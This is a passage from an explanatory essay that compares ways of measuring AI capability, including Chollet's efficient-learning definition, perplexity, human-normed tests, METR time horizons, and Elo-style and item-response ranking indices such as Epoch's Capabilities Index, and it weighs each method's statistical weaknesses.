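This second measure, generality, can't rank models by itself. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves everything up to difficulty 4. The formula gives the weaker model a generality of about 3.5 and the stronger one about 0.4, because the weaker model's successes are bunched at the easy end. Generality describes how orderly a model's successes are, so a reader also needs to know how far up the difficulty scale those successes go.

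### Intelligence as efficient learning

Universal intelligence counts only the rewards that an agent collects, so an agent that starts with a perfect strategy for every simple environment would score very highly without learning anything. In his 2019 article *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, who created the original ARC benchmark, proposes a definition meant to exclude such cases.

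As Gurevich explains, Chollet separates skill, which is how well a system does a task such as chess, from the process that produces it. A developer can raise a system's skill by supplying more training data or building in more knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and one needs a hundred games to reach a level of chess that the other reaches in a million, the faster learner is more intelligent on this evidence, although they now play equally well.

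Efficiency here has to take account of several things:

- Priors are what the system already knows before it meets the task.
- Experience is what it sees while learning. Chollet describes this as a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the training covered.
- Scope is the range of tasks over which the tester makes the comparison.

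A system gets more credit for reaching a given level of skill with less prior knowledge and less experience, and for doing so on tasks where its training helps less.

Chollet expresses these ideas with program lengths, as Legg and Hutter do. For generalisation difficulty, he takes the shortest program that solves the final test to the required standard. He then takes the shortest program that can produce that solution from the best solution to the training tasks. The difficulty is the second program's length divided by the first's. If the full solution takes 100 bits and only 1 more bit is needed after training, the difficulty is 1/100. If training doesn't help, it is 1.

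The choice of reference machine is a problem here too. Gurevich takes the same example of 1 and 100 bits and imagines another programming language in which both programs are a million bits longer. The ratio becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that training had nearly solved now appears almost as hard to generalise to as possible. He accepts that one could, in principle, choose a language with as little built-in information as possible, but the lengths would still be uncomputable. He also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with this formalism, and he thinks the approach doesn't really need it. That seems fair, because one can measure how many examples a system needs to master a task without knowing the length of any shortest program.

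Chollet introduces human assumptions when he turns the definition into a test. To compare learners fairly, the tester has to control what they know at the start. ARC assumes only part of what psychologists call core knowledge, the knowledge people are born with or are predisposed to learn soon after birth. This includes seeing the world as separate objects, recognising that some of those objects pursue goals, and understanding basic number and geometry. Psychologists compiled this list by studying people, and a learner with a different starting point might find the puzzles harder or easier for reasons unrelated to how efficiently it learns.

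Language models are difficult to assess under this definition because they train on a very large body of text before they attempt their first ARC puzzle. Testers who count that training as experience will find the model extremely inefficient compared with a child, but they could reach the opposite conclusion if they count it as prior knowledge, as one might treat an adult's schooling. The definition requires testers to account for both experience and prior knowledge but does not specify how to separate them.

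The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a more basic doubt when Gurevich asked him about the definition. He agreed that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. People use "intelligence" for many different things, and Valiant thought it would be hard to show that any formal model matches ordinary usage. Efficient learning is surely part of what people mean by the word, but no experiment will settle whether it is all they mean, because that is a question about the word itself.

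### Prediction error

Prediction is closely related to these definitions and much easier to measure. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score its predictions, a tester takes existing text and checks the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and checks the probability it gives to "chocolate".

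The log-loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1 adds 0 nats to the total, one with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-loss, so a loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4. On average, a model with that perplexity is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens.

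A program that can predict most of what comes next in a text can also store the text in fewer bits. This connects prediction to K, which measures the most that any program could compress something. A tester can calculate a model's log-loss but cannot calculate K.

But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the text and the tokeniser, the program that cuts the text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokeniser cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens, and the model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, or 500 in total. Another model's tokeniser cuts the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and that model's total loss is also 500 nats. Its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2, so it looks much worse, although both models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the length of the passage in bytes removes this problem, because both models then score 0.5 nats,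 or about 0.72 bits, per byte.

No such conversion exists for losses on different texts. Repetitive computer code is easier to predict than a novel, and a model does better on the kind of material it trained on. Contamination can also lower the loss.

Even on one text with one tokeniser, equal drops in loss can reflect very unequal gains in ability. Suppose only ten of 1,000 tokens of mathematics depend on solving the problem. If one model raises its probability for those ten from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by about 0.022 nats. If another raises its probability for the other 990 from 0.50 to 0.52, its loss falls by about 0.039 nats. The second model has the lower loss, but only the first has learned to solve the problem.

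### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Companies rarely publish such figures for their best models, but OpenAI did in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post charts the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining (the main phase of training on text) but not the further training that prepares them for tasks. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI excludes from training.

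| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | below 2.2 | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | further major abilities, which Pachocki expects but cannot name |

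Pachocki believes a measure based on perplexity could become a shared benchmark for general intelligence. The figures show that OpenAI's base models have become better at predicting this code. They improved steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power. Raschka is impressed by how well the measure still tracks performance as people perceive it.

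The link between particular values and particular abilities is weaker evidence. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that most things about AI models improve over time, so perplexity and mathematical skill would move together even if one did not cause the other. OpenAI could test this link better by naming the abilities it expects at 0.70 before it gets there.

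The chart also leaves out much progress. By thezvi's reading, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness, because reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity.

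He also concedes that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text. Any text is partly unpredictable, so the floor is above zero. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same fall removes only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but without knowing the floor he can't say how large a leap to expect from a given gain.

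OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text.

Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the numbers are directly comparable. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called access to OpenAI's text a special case and suggested other developers might need to report bits per byte and agree on new test texts.

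Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. The other measurements would be essential because, under a limit on perplexity alone, a developer could stop improving its base model and still make the finished system far more capable, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

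## People as the standard

Unlike definitions based on program length or prediction error, most announcements compare a model with people, because readers already have a rough idea of what people can do. Testers can give the model a test designed for people and compare its score with human results. They can also measure what share of people can solve the model's tasks, or time people on tasks to find how long a task must take a person before the model usually fails. Each method uses particular people as the standard, so "human level" could mean the level of a good graduate, a member of the public solving puzzles or a freelance programmer.

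### Human test norms

A raw score on an intelligence test means little without other people's scores to compare it with, so test makers first try the questions on a large sample and derive norms from the spread of scores. An IQ of 115, for example, means that a person did better than about 84% of the population the sample represents. AI developers have made similar comparisons with exams. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's results on the SAT, the LSAT and other tests with the distribution of human scores.

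Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further by basing a definition of AGI on the psychology behind such tests. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also uses in his example. Psychologists developed it through more than a century of statistical work on which test results correlate in people. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, give each a tenth of the total score, and list narrower tasks under each. They describe the tasks instead of fixing a dataset, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time.

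| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

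Both models are now old, but the profile is still informative. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

GPT-5's total of 57% means that it earned 57 of 100 points under these weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. It does not mean that GPT-5 did better than 57% of people or has 57% of a graduate's intelligence. The 100% mark represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not the average of a tested group, so many real graduates would presumably fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and be badly impaired by what amounts to amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

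*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the same theory but combines the abilities differently. It argues that in people, an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole, so a strong ability should not fully make up for a weak one. If a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth, its ordinary average is 91%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 79%, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight, is 53%. A single zero makes both of these means zero. GPT-5 has a zero, so its overall score can be anywhere from 57%, its ordinary average, to zero, depending on how much strong abilities are allowed to compensate for weak ones.

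Models make up for their lack of lasting memory by keeping very long texts in view, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create a brittle illusion of generality. That may be true, but a person who keeps good notes also relies on a workaround, and an employer wouldn't usually mind. Whether to mark a system down for workarounds depends on whether the test is meant to measure human-like abilities or the ability to get work done.

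### Whether the tests keep their meaning

The main objection to using people as the standard is that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving a machine such a test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not indicate death, as it would in a person.

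Their argument rests on how psychologists construct a test. In the simplest version, a person's score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait, such as reasoning ability, αᵢ is a baseline for that question, and εᵢ is noise. The loading, λᵢ, says how strongly the trait shows up in the answers. Researchers estimate these numbers from people's answers. To use the same test on another group, they need measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Repeating a list of digits, for example, is a decent test of memory in people, who have to hold the list in mind. A language model still has the digits in its input while it answers, so a perfect score may tell us much less.

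Matching averages do not establish invariance, which requires that a test measure the same thing in programs as in people. Personality questionnaires often ask for answers from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some questions, so that "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" count in opposite directions. If half the questions are reversed, a program that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on half of them and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. Human averages in one sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program's average looks like a normal person's. Sühr and colleagues cite earlier work that found this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

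They also think the mistake causes practical problems. People who pass the bar exam tend to have other habits that a lawyer needs, but a model can pass it and still invent cases. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI.

A defender of the AGI definition could answer that it describes a level of performance, so a system that does everything on the list qualifies, however it works inside. The list would then be a set of criteria, to use Salaudeen and colleagues' word, and nobody would need to infer a trait. This reply works for the individual results. GPT-5's failure to retain new information matters to its users even if "memory" means something different in a machine. But Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Salaudeen, say they want to know whether systems have the underlying abilities that the tests isolate in people, and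 answering that requires inferring a trait.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, credits the psychological approach with using a theory that was not developed to judge AI. It adds that later choices, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the scores, lack that independence. It leaves open whether the adapted items measure the same property in machines as in people, and says that validating them on people cannot settle this.

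Researchers could test for invariance by giving the same questions to many models and many people and comparing the loadings. But a proper sample of models is hard to find. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many are variants of a few originals. Sühr and colleagues would rather develop new traits that describe how models differ, though they accept that ordinary benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Rankings have often stayed similar when researchers rebuilt a test with fresh questions, but they are less stable when the models were trained on different data, which casts doubt on comparisons with people.

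### Human pass rates

Benchmark makers can avoid most of the argument about traits by asking only whether people can do the tasks. This matters especially for the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are meant to contain problems that are easy for people and hard for machines. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025, ARC Prize tested more than 400 members of the public in person. A puzzle could be in the scored sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts.

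ARC Prize gives its human panel a score of 100%, although the average participant scored about 60%. A model that scores 80% does better on these puzzles than the average participant but worse than the panel. A developer and a sceptic could therefore each cite an accurate human score and draw opposite conclusions.

The panel figure shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that the puzzles are easy. If ten people each have a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62%, so a fairly hard puzzle would often pass the check.

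ARC Prize reports that people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, the collection on which Astra scored 99.9%. The scoring also accounts for efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Astra's score therefore means that it completed nearly all the games in about as few actions as the people who set the baseline, which is a stronger result than completing them alone.

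The choice of problems can also distort the comparison. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmark makers often pick problems because current models fail them. Such a set will favor people, just as a set of long multiplications would favor models.

### Human working time

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, wanted a measure that would cover models as different as GPT-2 and the latest agents. They rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then found the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

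METR's original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies took eight hours. The people who attempted the tasks were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made over 800 attempts, taking 2,529 hours in all. METR normally rates a task by the geometric mean of the successful times, but it used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

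A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and α sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%.

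A model with a horizon of 120 minutes and an α of 0.7 per doubling would have a σ(1.4), or about 80%, chance of success on a 30-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. On an eight-hour task, two doublings longer, its chance would be about 20%. If the curve held that far, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 76 seconds or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate one.

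The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

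METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. The table also includes a figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and a November figure for Astra from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

| Model | Task length, in human time | Confidence interval |
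|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not given |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the January figures are no longer current. The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could fail, and it needs plenty of tasks both easier and harder than the point where a model succeeds half the time to locate that point. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

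Human data are also scarcest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five. It relied on estimates for the rest, so the top of the scale depended heavily on people's guesses about how long the tasks would take others.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. The lengths of the new tasks are again estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). I put more weight on the claim that Astra can do much longer tasks than its predecessors than on the figure of a week.

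### Whose hours they are

METR's contractors were skilled, but they were new to each problem. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on some real issues from METR's own code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

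*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tests how much the choice of people could change the results. METR's ratings leave out failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. Taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that half the people fail. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because if every human time is wrong by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could be wrong if stronger people took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this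 without more data from METR.

Witkin is much more critical in *Against the METR graph*. He thinks the human sample is too small and biased, and the tasks are so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer has to be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. METR acknowledges these limits. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks, though the trend over time was similar for messier and cleaner ones.

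Results from real work give some support to the critics. TechRadar reports that in OpenAI's internal figures for October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research assignments on their own, up from 13% in March. They completed just under half of the two-to-four-hour assignments, which are far shorter than a week. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in real research. Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is measured. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, then METR's factor of 5 to 18 would explain much of the gap. It would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A fixed difference between two groups of people should not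 affect the growth rates.

### What a doubled horizon means

Even if human times were measured perfectly, it would be unclear how to interpret the scale. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to rating a problem's difficulty by how long an expert needs to solve it. Human time does predict how often models succeed, which partly answers his objection. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate.

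A more serious objection accepts this and asks about the logarithm. Suppose each extra step of difficulty doubles the time a person needs:

t = 2^(d − a)

where d is the task's difficulty and a is the person's ability. Psychologists who study how long people take over test questions often use models of this kind, in which a more able person is faster by some constant multiple. Now suppose a model of capability m succeeds half the time on tasks of difficulty m. Its horizon is 2^(m − a), so if its capability rises by one equal step every four months, its horizon doubles every four months. The chart would show exponential growth even though capability was rising in a straight line.

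Nothing in METR's data rules this out. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that seven-hour increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5, and few people who have used both models would say it was.

One could argue that because employers pay for hours of work, a system that can complete tasks twice as long might be worth roughly twice as much. This is reasonable if "capability" means economic usefulness, but it requires the time horizon to predict usefulness, which is doubtful because the test tasks are tidier than real work. The argument also doesn't show whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

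Difficulty for a model may not rise evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Part of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the easier 2-to-30-minute range.

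The chart supports the claim that newer models can complete tasks that take people longer, and it gives a fairly robust rate of increase, measured in human hours. The chart can't show whether the models' underlying capability is speeding up without a further assumption about how hours relate to capability.

### When systems outperform the people

Each way of using people as a reference becomes less useful as systems improve. The AGI score stops at 100%, so it can't distinguish a system that just matches an educated adult from one that is far better. A pass rate has the same ceiling. Working time has no ceiling in principle, but it can't be measured for a problem nobody has solved, and measuring it for long tasks is very expensive. Timing three people on each of thirty week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours, well over the total for METR's original study, and more if some of them failed.

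One option is to compare people and AI agents by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would produce the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and found horizons between $0 and $3,300. The metric has no pass mark, and it would still distinguish among systems that all beat people at small budgets. But METR based the human figure on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and it stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

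People can also act as judges. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The judges must be experts who can recognize a useful evaluation, but they don't have to do the task themselves. Their judgment is more subjective than an automatic score, and it works only if they can tell good work from bad, which may get harder if models become better at the work than they are.

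## Ranking models against one another

Comparisons with people become less useful as systems outperform them, so an alternative is to compare models only with each other. Calling a system "the world's most intelligent model" already makes such a comparison. The results can be put in a table, which the Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each question or benchmark. Several methods reduce this table to one number per model, and any of them will produce a ranking. It is much harder to show how far apart the models are, or that the number is related to intelligence.

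### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. He proposed that everyone has some amount of a general ability, g, and that each test draws on it to some degree:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

If all the scores have the same average and spread, this model predicts that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, the λs. Tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. With three tests, some set of loadings usually fits, so a fit is little evidence for the model. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so there may be no loadings that fit.

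Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, as people do. Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 that scores on twelve tests correlated at 0.73 on average across 591 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a higher average correlation, 0.79, in a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Zhu used the 96 configurations (each one model at one effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and Zhu found only one factor using a statistical rule chosen in advance.

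Other researchers have found more factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 29 models' results on 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. Some of the difference comes from their rules for deciding whether to keep another factor, so the number of abilities attributed to models still depends on the method.

### Elo ratings

Chess players solved a similar problem without any test questions. An Elo rating summarises a player's results against other players, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

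P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Equal ratings mean even odds of winning. A lead of 200 points means odds of about 3 to 1, and a lead of 400 means 10 to 1. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the lower-rated side won.

The same method works for language models if someone can judge which one won. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency* explains why the site pairs models with similar ratings. The information in one comparison is P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the first model wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one model is a 99% favourite, so one even match gives as much information as about 25 of the lopsided ones.

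If the Elo formula fits, equal differences in rating always mean the same thing, which isn't true of most test scores. An extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8 against every opponent, weak or strong. In chess, a player's odds are nearly all we want to know, because being good at chess mostly means winning.

Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons predict how often one model will beat another, but they don't measure how much better it is. A sprinter who wins every race by a tenth of a second is only slightly faster than her rival. Similarly, a model that wins 99.9% of coding comparisons has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but its code may have been only slightly better each time. Chatbot Arena's ratings also depend on what its visitors like and which versions of their models developers choose to enter. The rating formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500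 points to every rating changes no prediction, and a league of terrible players could have the same ratings as a league of brilliant ones.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Elo's formula also works when a model "plays" against a question. The model wins by answering correctly, and the question's rating is its difficulty. This is the simplest version of item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Psychologists call this ability a latent trait because nobody observes it directly.

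Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies this idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. They wanted to study progress over several years, which is difficult with single benchmarks. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on very hard mathematics, and recent models all score close to 100% on easy tests. The index links the benchmarks together with one formula:

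score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, but neither took the other benchmark. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. If both slopes are 1, the third model's scores therefore put it 2 units above the old model and 1 unit below the new one, so the new model is 3 units more capable than the old one.

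Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks at once. The formula doesn't fix the zero or the size of the unit. For example, adding 5 to every C and every D changes none of the predicted scores. They set the difficulty of an easy benchmark called WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

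The formula works quite well for something so simple. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. It also tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85, although the two projects use different tasks. Its errors differed between model families. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they used one to find out whether the simplest approach would be useful.

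The results depend on which benchmarks are included. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count twice, even with the same questions. Ho and colleagues checked how much this matters by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in the full data and by between 0.43 and 0.64 in nearly all of the reduced versions. They also found that models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers publicise than on those they don't. That is less than three months' progress, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

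### Whether the steps are equal

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. This would make it an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in what is being measured. People need an interval scale, not just a ranking of the models, to say that progress is speeding up or that one release was a bigger advance than another.

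The spacing between models depends on the curve the formula uses to turn scores into capability. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. The logistic curve puts the gaps between them at about 1.0 and 2.0 units, so the second improvement was twice as large as the first. But statisticians also use other S-shaped curves, such as the complementary log-log curve, which isn't symmetrical and gives a model with score p a capability of ln(−ln(1 − p)). A third option is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%.

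| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the last column is comparable. All three curves put the models in the same order, but the second improvement is either 2 or 1.4 times as large as the first, depending on the curve.

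Scores on many benchmarks could in principle rule out a bad curve, because with such a curve no single set of capabilities would fit them all, but so far they haven't. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with the straight line, the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well.

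A more basic problem is that the formula assumes all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. It's hard to see why this should be true of a trivia quiz, a coding test and a computer game. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the data determine only the order of the models. One could replace every capability C with C³, bend each benchmark's curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. Models equally spaced at 1, 2 and 3 would then be unequally spaced at 1, 8 and 27.

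A tester could instead use only questions with the same slope. A given gain in ability would then multiply the odds of success on every question by the same amount, as in Elo. This is a real interval scale, but it measures the odds of answering those questions correctly. Data about right and wrong answers cannot show whether equal gains on that scale are equal gains in mathematical ability.

None of this matters for many purposes, such as when a customer choosing between two models needs only their order. The general shape of the index also survives most reasonable changes of curve, since its values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. But that correlation is weak evidence that the index measures the speed of progress, because ranks are a poor measure of it. A developer that released ten small upgrades instead of one large one would move its best model up ten places without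 having built anything better.

### Benchmarks that change with the models

The index's best-known finding is that progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizon also began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. When Epoch AI separates reasoning models from other models, the reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the others by 6.

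Critics argued in 2026 that there is "no good y-axis" for AI capability, and that this acceleration could come from the tests. Benchmark makers choose questions that current models partly fail, and developers then train for those benchmarks, so the tests and the models change together. If capability growth slowed just as new benchmarks became better at separating similar models, progress might still look steady. The index is supposed to correct for this through α, but the correction relies on every benchmark's curve having the same shape.

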